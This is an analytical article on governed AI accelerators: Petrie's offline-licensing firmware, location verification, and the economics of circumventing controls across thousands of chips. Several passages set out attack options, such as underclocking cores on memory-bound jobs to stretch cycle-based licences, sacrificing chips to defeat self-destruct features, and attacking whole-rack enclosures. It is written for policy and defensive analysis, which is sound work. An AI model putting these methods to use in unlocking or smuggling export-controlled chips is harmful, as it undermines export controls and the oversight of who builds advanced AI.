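# Circumventing governed AI chips: how the need for full performance at scale limits attackers

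## Governed chips and the argument from scale

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic behind large AI models. It performs enormous numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel on data from very fast memory. Most accelerators in data centers are specialised graphics processors, or GPUs, and the American company Nvidia designs the best-known ones. A developer who trains a large model links thousands of accelerators into a cluster and spreads the training across them.

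Governments that want a say in who builds advanced AI models have focused on controlling chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons: large training runs need physical sites that draw a lot of power, a state can cut off the supply of advanced chips, and computing work can be counted in operations. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but those rules apply at the point of sale. According to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), neither the exporter nor the Commerce Department can reliably find out who holds a chip once it has gone abroad. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers moved over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

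A governed chip is an accelerator with a built-in mechanism that limits, licenses or reports its use. Circumvention means making the chip work without the authorisation or reporting that the mechanism requires. The argument from scale is that someone who unlocks one chip is still far from having a cluster. It is a reply to the objection that owners have physical possession of the chip and can do anything to it. Hobbyists, for example, got past many of the locks on game consoles.

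### How offline licensing works

Under offline licensing, a chip stops working after a set amount of use unless it receives a new signed licence. Aarne et al. and Kulp et al. proposed the idea in outline. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, then worked out a deliberately minimal version that a manufacturer could deliver as an update to firmware, the low-level software that a chip loads when it starts.

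Each licence in this design is a small file containing the number of clock cycles it permits, the identity of the one chip it is for, and a serial number. The regulator signs the file with a private cryptographic key. The chip's firmware contains the matching public key, which lets the chip confirm that the licence came from the regulator and that nobody has altered it.

At power-up the chip first runs secure boot, which checks that its firmware carries the manufacturer's cryptographic signature. The chip then searches its permanent memory for a licence that passes four tests. The identity in the licence must match the chip, so that an owner cannot copy one licence onto thousands of chips. The serial number must be higher than any the chip has used before, so that the owner cannot reuse a licence. The allowance must be a sensible figure, which rules out negative numbers. The signature must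 be valid. If no licence passes, the chip returns an error message and does no computing. If one passes, the chip stores its serial number, adds the allowance to a usage meter and works normally. The meter counts down with each clock cycle, and at zero the chip halts and searches for a licence again.

Petrie's sample licence permits $10^{15}$ cycles, which lasts about 7.7 days of continuous use at 1.5 billion cycles a second, a round figure for a modern accelerator. Petrie chose cycles over finer measures of work because every AI chip can already count them and the aim was only to switch chips on or off. An owner gains no extra work by running the chip slowly, because a slower clock reduces the work done and the cycles used in the same proportion. Chips usually have several clocks, and the design could compare them to detect tampering.

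The record of used licences needs the most care, because an owner who could rewrite the memory that holds it could reuse one old licence indefinitely. Petrie's preferred store is a bank of eFuses, on-chip fuses that a chip can blow once and never restore, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. A chip with 100 spare eFuses that used one for each 7.7-day licence would run out after about 770 days of use. A regulator could extend this by issuing larger allowances, but a stolen chip would then run for longer. For chips with no secure memory to spare, Petrie suggests generating a new request containing random data at each start. An old reply would then not work, but the owner would need a new one from the regulator every time the chip started.

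The regulator does not have to send a shutdown signal. If an inspection finds that chips are missing, the regulator stops issuing licences for them, and the chips use up the licences they have. The chips do not need an internet connection either, because the owner of an isolated cluster can collect their identities and send them to the regulator, by email if necessary. One drawback is that honest owners lose whatever remains of a licence whenever a chip loses power. Owners could also stockpile licences to use after the regulator cuts them off. To prevent this, Petrie proposes making owners prove that they have used their old licences before they receive more.

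### Locks and reports

That proof would rest on attestation, in which a chip gathers facts about itself, such as its firmware version, and signs them with a private key that stays on the device. The manufacturer knows the matching public key, so it can tell a real report from a forged one.

A location check builds on the same ability. Transformer's September 2025 article *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the version that Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) and others favour. A trusted server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, the chip replies with its authenticated identity, and the server times the round trip. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply after time $t$ means the chip is at most $ct/2$ away, where $c$ is the speed of light. A round trip of ten milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500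 kilometres. Slow cables and busy switches only lengthen $t$, so they can make a chip seem farther away than it is but not nearer.

These checks look cheap. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* concluded that software alone could verify the location of existing chips. The institute estimated that this would take 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner that he and two colleagues at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had compared timed signals with physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software and several kinds of geolocation. Only physical inspections and timed signals met all their criteria, which were that a method be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In more than ten million simulated scenarios, physical inspections never found more diverted chips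 per dollar than timed signals did.

A chip that fails a location check keeps computing. The check gives investigators a lead, and everything after that depends on people. A smuggler must alter every locked chip or feed it forged input to make it run, but may be able to evade a location check just by leaving the chips disconnected. Disconnecting them doesn't slow them or damage any hardware, though the missing reports are conspicuous. The argument from scale therefore applies fully to locks such as offline licensing, but it applies to location checks only where the attacker needs the chips to keep sending reports, and to send false ones. A regulator can combine the two by withholding licences from chips that stop reporting.

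### Two kinds of attacker

A hobbyist who cracks a consumer device needs only one that works. If the first three units break, the hobbyist can buy a fourth. It hardly matters if the working one runs a little slowly or crashes once a day, because its owner can restart it. A hobbyist who publishes the method has no further work to do, since everyone else who wants an unlocked device does the work themselves and bears their own failures.

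A cluster attacker needs many circumvented chips working together. Grunewald told Transformer that smuggled consignments range from a handful of GPUs to shipments of 10,000 that go straight into a data center. A buyer of 10,000 governed chips has to do all the work of circumventing them and absorb every failure. Large models are also usually trained synchronously, which means every chip must finish a step before the next one begins, so one slow or failed chip holds up the whole cluster.

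### The argument

Set out in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. The attacker needs many chips, in the thousands for a large training run.
2. The chips must run near their rated speed.
3. They must run for weeks without hand work on individual chips.
4. The available attacks are per-chip attacks: the attacker must repeat the work on every chip, and each time it costs labour, ruined chips, speed or reliability.
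5. No class break is available, that is, no single success, such as a firmware flaw or a stolen key, that unlocks every chip of a type at almost no extra cost.

The defender, meaning the regulator and the chipmaker together, can therefore succeed without making chips unbreakable, as long as circumventing thousands of them costs more than the cluster is worth to the attacker or more than the attacker would pay for computing power elsewhere.

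A rough formula helps to see how the premises work together. Let $P$ be the price of a chip, $c$ the cost of attacking one chip, $y$ the yield (the share of attacked chips that still work afterwards), $s$ the fraction of rated speed that the survivors reach, and $u$ the fraction of the time that they are up and running. Let $F$ be the one-time cost of developing the attack, and $N$ the number of full-speed chips whose output the attacker wants. Each full-speed chip's worth of computing then costs

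$$\frac{F}{N} + \frac{P + c}{y\,s\,u}.$$

For the hobbyist, $N$ is 1 and nearly all the expense is $F$, the months spent finding a way in. For the cluster attacker, $F/N$ shrinks and the second term dominates. Suppose, for illustration, that the attack costs a tenth of the chip's price, 90 percent of chips survive it, and the survivors reach 80 percent of rated speed and run 90 percent of the time. The attacker then pays about $1.7P$ for what an authorised customer gets for $P$. The formula treats the chips as independent, so it understates the attacker's losses in synchronous training. A class break, however, brings $c$ close to zero and leaves $y$, $s$ and $u$ near 1, so the attacker pays little more than the ordinary price. The other four premises therefore give the defender almost no protection unless the last one holds.

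The argument is therefore about price, and a price 70 percent higher would not deter a government with a large budget and no other supplier. The price needed to deter a buyer depends on the buyer's alternatives. Chinese companies, for example, have rented time on Nvidia chips in overseas data centers, according to a Reuters report in Hong Kong's The Standard. A firm that can rent has less reason to pay for circumvention than one with no alternative, which will tolerate a good deal of waste.

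Size also helps the attacker in some respects. The one-time cost is spread over more chips. A buyer of 10,000 chips can sacrifice fifty for practice, which makes any feature that destroys a chip when it detects tampering much less effective, because the attacker can learn from the destroyed chips and change the method for the next ones. An attacker converting 10,000 chips would also hire technicians, build fixtures and automate what they could, and $c$ would fall with practice. How much scale helps therefore depends largely on whether the work on each chip can be turned into a production line, which has to be assessed separately for each attack.

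Petrie concedes that the 2024 design has no special protection against attacks on the hardware itself, but adds that such attacks might need expensive equipment and could be hard to apply reliably to thousands of chips. Following Kulp and colleagues, Petrie gives priority to defending against attacks that an owner could apply cheaply at that scale. This is a judgement, and Petrie gives no measured yields or costs to support it. The argument also depends heavily on there being no class break, yet the paper's own list of threats includes several possible ones: a leaked regulator's key, a stolen manufacturer's key and a single flawed firmware release that owners could go on exploiting indefinitely.

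Petrie's later work addresses this concern in the hardware. In Ansari's summary, one design scatters thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each of which checks for a licence and withholds an essential operation without one. Another, FlexHEG, which Petrie developed with colleagues, puts enforcement in a single auxiliary processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure. Ansari considers the enclosure easier to harden but notes that it creates a single point of failure, while the scattered blocks are strong because they are redundant. In the formula, this redundancy raises $c$ and lowers $y$ on every chip.

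Ansari defends imperfect security on different grounds. Ansari distinguishes commercial actors, well-resourced non-state groups and nation states, and argues that governance hardware should aim to be tamper-evident, so that interference leaves traces for an inspector to find, as in the International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards on nuclear material. The argument from scale does not depend on inspectors, so it matters most for chips that have already disappeared to places inspectors cannot go. But it requires chips that are more resistant to tampering, and CNAS warned in 2024 that makers of commercial mechanisms do not typically design them to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

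### Where things stand in December 2026

American policy has so far favoured reporting. The main bill is the Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025. In the first week of December 2026, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the final approval needed to include it in the annual defence bill, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. It was not yet law, but Congress has passed the defence bill every year for half a century.

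The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips that go abroad. The text that a House committee approved in March 2026, quoted in Rehman (2026), *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, gives the department up to a year to do so. It defines the mechanism broadly enough to include software, firmware, hardware and periodic audits at the buyer's site, so an unmodified chip could comply if an auditor visits. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the 2025 draft contained no language suggesting mandatory kill switches, barred features that could disable a chip without due process, and put off measures such as performance throttling until after a feasibility study.

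Nvidia has moved in the same direction. On 30 November 2026 the company said that it would require some overseas cloud providers that specialise in AI to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies which chips they have and where, for Commerce Department audits. Nvidia introduced the tool in 2025, and it covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs, according to CBS News in *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. A light program on the customer's servers collects basic data about the GPUs and their host machines and sends it to Nvidia's cloud platform. World Journal, in *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*, notes that the tool is neither a built-in GPS unit nor a remote off-switch. It can document a fleet only if the customer runs it, which a smuggler has no reason to do.

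Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who has worked as a physicist and designed chips, has made the proposal closest to a lock. In 2025 he told Reuters he planned a bill to track chips and stop them from booting without a proper licence. The Chip Security Act, which he cosponsors, covers only the tracking. In November 2026, according to the Spanish-language news site Infobae's account of an interview with MIT Technology Review, he said that he would introduce a stricter bill the following year, requiring an advanced chip to verify its licence before it could connect. Foster also said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the location requirements, though they put nothing in writing and Nvidia has not confirmed it. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the same requirements untested and potentially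 infeasible. Both remarks concern the location requirements, not whether Nvidia could build a licence check that withstands attack.

No data-center accelerator publicly known to be on sale in December 2026 needs a regulator's licence to run. Some manufacturers sell what CNAS calls operating licences, commercial arrangements that let the manufacturer deactivate certain features of a chip remotely. Nvidia said in 2025 that its chips contain no kill switches. Petrie thought in 2024 that a firmware version of offline licensing could be ready within a year. Two years later, Ansari still rated on-chip metering as needing research. Ansari cited one assessment that found no functional prototypes and another that estimated 18 months to four years for development, plus four more years before enough chips carried the mechanism. So nobody has had an accelerator that needs a regulator's licence to attack,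 and evidence on what circumvention would cost has to come from attacks on other chips and from what is known about how accelerators behave in large clusters.

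## How many chips an attacker needs

The number of chips an attacker must compromise depends on the attacker's goal. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, observe that someone stealing sensitive data might have to break into only one device, while someone escaping a licence requirement might have to modify thousands or millions. Many goals fall in between. The counts below are rough and assume chips like Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-center GPU.

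| Aim | Chips to circumvent | Must the chips work together? |
|---|---|---|
| Steal a model's weights or other data | 1 | No |
| Fake reports | 1 for each chip misreported | No |
| Run one copy of a large open model | 16 to 24 | Yes |
| Fine-tune a large open model | About 160 for a week, or 40 for four weeks | Yes |
| Train a model like DeepSeek-V3 | About 2,000 for eight weeks | Yes |
| Train a model like Llama 3 405B | 16,000 | Yes |
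| Train at the frontier in 2026 | Probably 100,000 or more | Yes |

Model weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Petrie and Aarne note that compromising a single device could be enough to extract valuable weights. The device doesn't have to work afterwards, so the need for full performance at scale doesn't limit weight theft. Security strong enough to prevent someone from assembling an illicit cluster may still be too weak to protect the weights stored on a chip.

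To fake one chip's report, an attacker also needs only that chip. Each governed chip signs with its own private key, so a reply forged for one chip doesn't work for another. An owner who wants 10,000 smuggled chips to appear to be in Malaysia needs 10,000 working forgeries, unless a class break works on all the chips at once.

Memory sets the minimum number of chips needed to run an existing model. DeepSeek-V3, whose weights are public, has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each and 1,342 gigabytes at two. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so one copy needs at least 9 chips at one byte per parameter or 17 at two. Accelerators usually come eight to a server, so the practical figures are 16 and 24. A company with millions of users would need thousands of chips to run many copies, but the copies don't depend on one another, so a failed chip stops only one of them.

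Fine-tuning a model, or training it further for a particular purpose, typically takes less than 1 percent of the computing work of the original training, according to an estimate Ansari cites. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips for 56 days, or about 2.75 million chip-hours. One percent of that is about 27,500 chip-hours, which 164 chips could do in a week. The share may be higher for recent models. Petrie and Aarne wrote in 2025 that it was unclear how far the reasoning models OpenAI had begun to release would shift computing away from the first, largest stage of training.

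Only training a large model from scratch clearly takes thousands of chips. Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s. DeepSeek used about an eighth as many chips, and those were H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. These figures are now dated. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) uses a cluster of 200,000 GPUs in its worked example. Ansari cites an estimate that the computation used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. After two years at that pace, a run as long as Llama 3's would need 16 times as many H100s, or about 256,000. Newer chips do more work each, so fewer of them would be needed.

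*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025), which proposes scattering security blocks across the chip, aims to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips. That threshold covers a training run the size of Llama 3's but not DeepSeek-V3's, which needed only about a fifth of that threshold. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that a slightly smaller cluster can usually do the same work in slightly more time. For example, 8,000 chips need only 25 percent longer than 10,000. But an attacker can't use far fewer chips without a long delay. Work that occupies 200,000 chips for three months would occupy 10,000 of the same chips for five years, by which time the resulting model would be long out of date. Attackers are therefore most likely to need thousands of chips if they want to match the current frontier, and less likely if they are content to be a few years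 behind it.

### Learning on some chips and converting the rest

An attacker ruins some chips while working out a method and others while applying it. Security evaluators have long assessed these two stages separately. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a guide from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, defines identification as devising an attack and showing that it works, and exploitation as repeating it on another unit by following a script that the first attacker wrote. Evaluators give an attack points for the time, skill, equipment and number of units it requires, and a higher total means a harder attack. Needing more than 100 units adds three points in identification and six in exploitation. The guide treats an attack as not practical if it needs more than a certain number of units, which for products made in large numbers is 2,000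 for identification and 500 for exploitation.

These limits suit a criminal who wants to get into one valuable card. Someone building a cluster can tolerate far fewer losses in exploitation, because one ruined chip for every success doubles the number of chips to buy. Losses in identification matter much less at that scale, because test chips are part of $F$, the one-time cost in the cost formula for circumvented computing. If an attacker ruins 500 chips while learning, that adds 5 percent of a chip's price to each of 10,000 working chips, 24 percent to each of 2,048, and 31 times the price to each of 16. If 90 percent of chips survive exploitation, the losses add 11 percent to the price of each working chip at any scale.

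Self-destruction gives the defender only limited protection against an attacker with many chips. Petrie and Aarne describe several ways a chip could disable itself when its sensors detect tampering. Charged capacitors could send a damaging voltage through it. Antifuses, which are tiny connections that a high voltage closes permanently, could disable the chip for good by altering circuits throughout it. A more experimental option is a reactive material on the chip's surface that burns out critical parts. While the attacker is still learning, each mistake destroys a chip and may also destroy the evidence of what went wrong. However, the main attacker Petrie considers is a secret project with about $1 billion, or $100,000 for each chip in a 10,000-chip cluster. A project with that budget could ruin hundreds of chips and still continue.

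Once the attacker has a method that doesn't set off the sensors, chips self-destruct only when the attacker makes a mistake. This still reduces the yield a little, but it no longer protects the fleet. Protecting the fleet would require chips that differ enough that a method learnt on one often fails on the next. Petrie suggests putting several different security block designs in each chip so that no single weakness defeats all of them. That would lengthen the attacker's learning phase, but if every chip of a type carries the same mixture, the attacker still has to learn it only once.

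An attacker may also need fewer attacks than chips. Petrie and Aarne discuss tamper-resistant enclosures around one chip, one circuit board, a server tray or a whole rack, and they expect the larger ones to be quicker to design and deploy. But an attacker who defeats a large enclosure gets every chip inside. Nvidia's NVL72 rack holds 72 accelerators, so if the lock depended on the rack's enclosure, someone who needed 10,000 chips would have to repeat the attack only about 139 times.

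### Covert and overt attackers

The owner's need for secrecy also affects how many chips they can convert. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) distinguishes three settings for governed chips: minimally, covertly and openly adversarial. A covert attacker, such as a company in a regulated country, wants to break the rules undetected. CNAS concluded that tamper-evident chips could be secure enough where inspectors can visit occasionally.

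Random inspection works well here because large-scale tampering is hard to miss. If an owner has altered $m$ of $N$ chips and an inspector examines $k$ at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one altered chip is roughly

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{m}{N}\right)^k.$$

Suppose an inspector who can recognise tampering examines 50 chips chosen at random from a fleet of 10,000. The inspector has a 99.5 percent chance of finding at least one altered chip if the owner has altered 1,000, but only about a 5 percent chance if the owner has altered ten.

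Petrie and Aarne therefore expect a covert company to tamper only with chips where tampering is hard to catch or that it could plausibly report as lost or unavailable. The number of such chips depends on how strictly the regulator accounts for broken hardware. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* uses a rate of one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, an owner of 10,000 chips would have about 1,750 failures a year. Technicians can fix many of these without replacing the chip, but if a regulator accepted every reported failure as a lost chip, the owner could set aside nearly enough chips in a year for a run like DeepSeek-V3's. A regulator could prevent this by requiring owners to hand over dead chips.

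Petrie and Aarne think the risk of whistleblowers would limit a company's covert scheme to a few trusted employees, although they note that dozens took part in Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. A state secretly breaking a treaty could use hundreds of specialists.

A state might also have chips that inspectors don't know about. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), outsiders can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced to the companies that own them, and could probably trace much of the remainder, leaving around a million unaccounted for. That number is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The paper concludes that nobody can fully rule out a hidden facility with the computing power of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s, though the larger one would be difficult to conceal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial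 Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, is more optimistic about preventing the largest training runs. It expects that people could use undeclared chips to reach the treaty's lowest threshold, but that reaching the scale of training it prohibits would be "somewhat impractical".

An overt attacker, such as a state that openly abandons a treaty, has no inspectors to deceive, so only its resources limit how many chips it can convert. Petrie and Aarne imagine such a state assigning thousands of technical experts to look for flaws, then setting up a systematic process to disable the mechanism on one chip after another. They think whether this would work depends on the success rate, the supply of equipment, and the time and money each chip takes.

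Ansari is more confident that the cost would be prohibitive, calling it "economically implausible" even for highly capable states to edit or probe thousands of chips individually. But this conclusion depends on the cost per chip, which Ansari doesn't give. If a machine can convert one chip a day, 55 machines can convert 10,000 chips in six months, which many governments could manage. If each chip takes a machine a year, the same schedule needs 20,000 machines. Petrie and Aarne think states could probably defeat the best current enclosures, but say the marginal cost per device is difficult to estimate.

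### Objections to the chip count

One objection is that an attacker no longer needs thousands of chips in one place. Synchronous training needs very fast connections because chips pool their results after every step. Low-communication methods let groups of chips train separately for many steps before combining their results, so slow connections between sites are enough. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters this way, across continents and over ordinary internet connections. The groups training one of these models, INTELLECT-1, synchronised only every 38 minutes. Even the largest of these models is about a fortieth the size of Llama 3 405B, and Ansari's sources consider it unclear whether these methods can keep up with the frontier.

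Spreading training across several sites does little to change how many chips an attacker needs. A run like DeepSeek-V3's would still take about 2.75 million chip-hours, or more if the method is less efficient. The attacker could divide 2,048 chips among ten sites of about 205, but would still have to circumvent the controls on all 2,048. Smaller sites are easier to hide, though, and rules that restrict only the fast connections between chips would be much less effective. A failed chip might also do less damage, since it would hold up only its own site until the next synchronisation instead of stopping every chip.

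A well-funded group could afford this strategy. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) estimates that illicitly developing a model on the scale of Llama 3.1 405B under one proposed treaty's rules would cost about $441 million, less than half the budget of Petrie's secret $1 billion project. The paper finds that no single countermeasure would stop a determined state, but that chip tracking, whistleblowers, registration and ordinary intelligence work could together reveal a state acting covertly.

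Small models are a more serious problem for the premise. *Small models, big threats* (2026) estimated the computing power needed for misuse campaigns such as deepfakes, voice-cloning scams and networks of fake social media accounts. Ten V100s, data-center GPUs that Nvidia introduced in 2017, would exceed its upper estimate for every campaign, and a buyer could get them on eBay for thousands of dollars. People running these campaigns therefore don't need to circumvent even one governed chip. Regulators also couldn't easily extend locks to such small systems. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calculates that 100 high-end gaming GPUs match the computing power of 33 H100s, so controlling tens of AI chips would in practice mean controlling ordinary gaming hardware too. The argument from scale doesn't apply to these uses, and it will stop applying to others as developers make small models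 more capable.

Older chips without locks also weaken the premise that an attacker with a larger project needs thousands of governed chips. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in governance hardware would displace unlocked ones from frontier development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work on the new hardware. Until then, an attacker who could get 2,048 older chips could train a model like DeepSeek-V3 without circumventing anything. The premise becomes true only as unlocked chips wear out or fall too far behind in performance.

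Some buyers of smuggled chips want only a few, although each of the largest consignments that Grunewald described to Transformer would meet Petrie's threshold on its own. Someone with a handful of chips can run or fine-tune a model and, like the console hobbyist, may put up with slow or unreliable hardware. Such buyers don't need to unlock the chips themselves. Vendors at a market in Shenzhen have openly sold H100s, according to a New York Times report that Transformer cites, and a similar trader could buy governed chips in bulk, unlock them and sell the ones that still work. The trader could spread the cost of developing the attack over thousands of chips without having to make them work together. The price would rise, because unlocking each chip would take labour and some would be ruined.

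## What a slowed chip is worth

The second premise of the argument from scale is that circumvented chips must run near their rated speed. A slow chip is still worth having if it is cheap enough, so whether the premise holds depends on cost. Across thousands of chips, the one-time cost of developing the attack adds little to the cost of each. The effective cost per chip is then roughly the price of a chip plus the cost of unlocking it, divided by the product of yield, relative speed and the share of time the chip runs.

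Suppose a chip costs $30,000 and unlocking it takes $1,000 of work. Nine in ten chips survive the unlocking, and those run at 90 percent of their rated speed, 90 percent of the time. On average, each chip the attacker buys delivers 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 of a full-speed chip's output, so the attacker pays about $42,500 for the output of one full-speed chip, or 1.4 times the chip's price.

The cost of unlocking a chip matters less than the losses. If unlocking costs $5,000 a chip instead of $1,000, the total for each useful chip rises to about $48,000. A drop from 90 to 80 percent of full speed has the same effect. Lost speed matters more as chips become more expensive, because a slow chip wastes a share of its whole price. If the chip costs $375,000, roughly what Chinese grey-market sellers were asking for Nvidia's best in December 2026, the same drop in speed adds about $64,000 to the cost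 of each useful chip, while the extra $4,000 for unlocking adds only about $5,500.

An attacker also has to attack more chips if they run slower afterwards. To match 10,000 authorised chips, the attacker in this example has to buy and attack about 13,700, or about 24,700 if the surviving chips run at only half speed.

The formula leaves out power and hosting. Including the chip's own electricity would change the result little, since a 700-watt chip running all year uses about $600 worth at an assumed ten cents a kilowatt-hour. Servers, networking and buildings cost much more, and a slow chip takes up as much of them as a fast one. Low speed and frequent stoppages therefore raise these costs per unit of computing. A low yield does not, because chips destroyed during the attack take up no hosting.

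### Underclocking and the licence meter

Underclocking means running a chip below its rated clock speed. A chip's cores do a certain amount of arithmetic on each tick of the clock, so halving the clock speed halves the arithmetic they do per second. An attacker might underclock a chip to make a licence last longer, or because the attack has left the chip unreliable at full speed.

Slowing a chip hardly helps an attacker get around a licence that counts clock cycles, like the one in Petrie's design. At half speed the licence lasts twice as long, but the chip does the same amount of work before the licence runs out.

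This equivalence breaks down for some jobs, because an accelerator's memory has its own clock. Colangelo, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Job Power Elasticity for Power-Flexible AI Training*, found that a power limit slows the cores of an H200, a successor to the H100 with faster memory, but leaves its memory clock almost unchanged. Some jobs, especially generating text with a finished model, spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. Slowing the cores delays such a job only slightly, but a meter that counts core cycles runs down more slowly. If the cores ran at 60 percent of their normal speed and the chip did 90 percent of its normal work, the owner would get 1.5 times as much work from each licence.

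A regulator could prevent this by also counting memory cycles and deducting from the licence according to whichever count is higher relative to its rated speed. The same effect complicates Petrie's proposal to detect tampering by comparing clocks. Petrie notes that a failed comparison would have to trigger a destructive response, such as cancelling the rest of the licence. But the ratio between core and memory clocks changes whenever an honest operator limits a chip's power. The check would have to accept the full range of ratios this produces, which would also leave some room for tampering.

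A regulator could instead issue licences for a period of elapsed time, such as seven days from activation. A chip underclocked to half speed would then do only half the work before its licence ran out. The chip would need a trustworthy clock, though. Petrie and Aarne list accurate timekeeping among the features governance hardware needs for time-based rules. The clock would have to keep running while the chip was off, or the chip would have to get the time from a trusted outside source when it restarted. An attacker who slowed this clock without slowing the cores could do more work on each licence. Honest owners would also lose licence time whenever a chip was switched off for repair.

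### How much speed a power cap costs

Underclocking therefore matters mainly as a side effect of an attack. Lawful operators provide good evidence of how much it reduces performance, because many slow their chips on purpose by setting a power cap. The chip lowers its clock to stay under the cap, and the slower clock lets it run at a lower voltage, so power falls faster than speed.

Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era*, tested H100s and H200s, both rated at 700 watts, under power caps of 200 watts and above. On matrix multiplication, which keeps the cores busy, each extra 100 watts between 500 and 700 added only about 10 percent to speed. A chip capped at 500 watts therefore uses 29 percent less power and keeps about 83 percent of its speed. On a test that mainly moves data to and from memory, the H100 kept its full speed even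 at 200 watts. The H200, whose faster memory needs more power, slowed at 300 watts and below.

Training loses more. Colangelo and colleagues at Emerald AI ran 131 training jobs on up to 32 H200s with caps from 200 to 700 watts. For each job they divided the percentage of power saved by the percentage of speed lost and averaged the result over the caps. The average was above 1 for every job, so speed generally fell by a smaller percentage than power, but often not by much. The median was 1.27 for dense models, which use all their parameters for each piece of text. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of them, had a median of 1.43 in training from scratch and 2.10 in fine-tuning. If those ratios held at every cap, a 30 percent cut in power would slow the training of a dense model by 24 percent and the fine-tuning of a mixture-of-experts model by 14 percent.

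Those averages include very deep power cuts, so mild caps probably reduce performance less than the averages suggest. When the team left the 300- and 400-watt settings out of the average for its eight-chip jobs, the score rose in all but one job. The runs lasted only 30 minutes, so we can't tell from them how a slowed cluster behaves over weeks.

Running a finished model is even less sensitive to power caps, up to a point. *An Inquiry into Datacenter TCO for LLM Inference with FP8* (2025) found that an H100 capped at 400 watts generated text almost as fast as one with no cap. In *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026), chips from Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H100, produced about 48 tokens (short pieces of text) a second at every cap from 400 to 600 watts when handling one request at a time, but the rate fell by a factor of 3.1 at 300 watts. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode*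 (2026) found that caps from 280 to 700 watts changed the speed of small jobs by less than 2 percent, but a 280-watt cap slowed some large batches with long outputs by up to 44 percent.

An attack that limits a chip to 80 or 90 percent of its clock speed leaves the owner in much the same position as an honest operator who slows chips to save electricity. A regulator therefore can't treat slowness as a sign of tampering.

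An honest operator can benefit from capping the power of its chips when electricity is scarce and chips are plentiful. A building with seven megawatts for its accelerators can power 10,000 chips at 700 watts or 14,000 at 500 watts, and going by the matrix multiplication results, the 14,000 slower chips would do about 16 percent more work. An attacker who has to smuggle and unlock every chip usually has plenty of electricity but few chips. Power caps also slow every chip by a similar amount, while an attack may leave some chips slower than others, which is worse for synchronous training.

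### What slowness buyers have accepted

American export rules have produced a natural test of how slow a chip AI developers will accept. Nvidia made the H800 for the Chinese market, with about half the H100's bandwidth on NVLink, Nvidia's fast direct connection between chips. According to Petrie and Aarne, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s because it could not buy H100s.

DeepSeek adapted the model and its software to the hardware it had. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. DeepSeek also used lower-precision numbers in parts of the calculation to reduce computation and data movement, and overlapped computing with communication so that the chips kept working while data was in transit. Halving the speed of one important component did not stop a capable team from training a large model.

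DeepSeek's use of the H800 is weaker evidence about circumvented chips than it may seem. Every H800 had the same limit on how fast it could exchange data with other chips, DeepSeek's engineers knew about the limit in advance, and the chips still did arithmetic quickly. Software can reduce the amount of data that chips exchange, but it is harder to make up for slow arithmetic that way. Attacked chips might be slow in different ways, and their owner would have to test them to find out.

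In 2026, buyers of older and weaker chips accepted a much larger loss of speed. Rambler's *Чипы Nvidia более чем вдвое подорожали на черном рынке Китая*, a Russian-language summary of a Financial Times report from June, describes Chinese customers turning to the A100 and to gaming processors, which sellers can modify for AI work. Nvidia launched the A100 in 2020, and it does roughly a third as much arithmetic as an H100. The price of A100 servers rose from about 200,000 yuan at the end of 2025 to 600,000 yuan. One person in the trade told the newspaper that companies had no choice but to buy old models.

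Thubron covers the same report in *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million* and gives prices for the RTX 6000 Pro, a workstation card popular with AI start-ups for its 96 gigabytes of memory. Its price rose from about 50,000 yuan in January to as much as 130,000, or about 1,350 yuan per gigabyte. The B300, Nvidia's top Blackwell chip, has 288 gigabytes and cost about 3,500 yuan per gigabyte at June prices. Memory sets the minimum number of chips needed to run a model, so a start-up that only wants to run models can reasonably choose the slower card.

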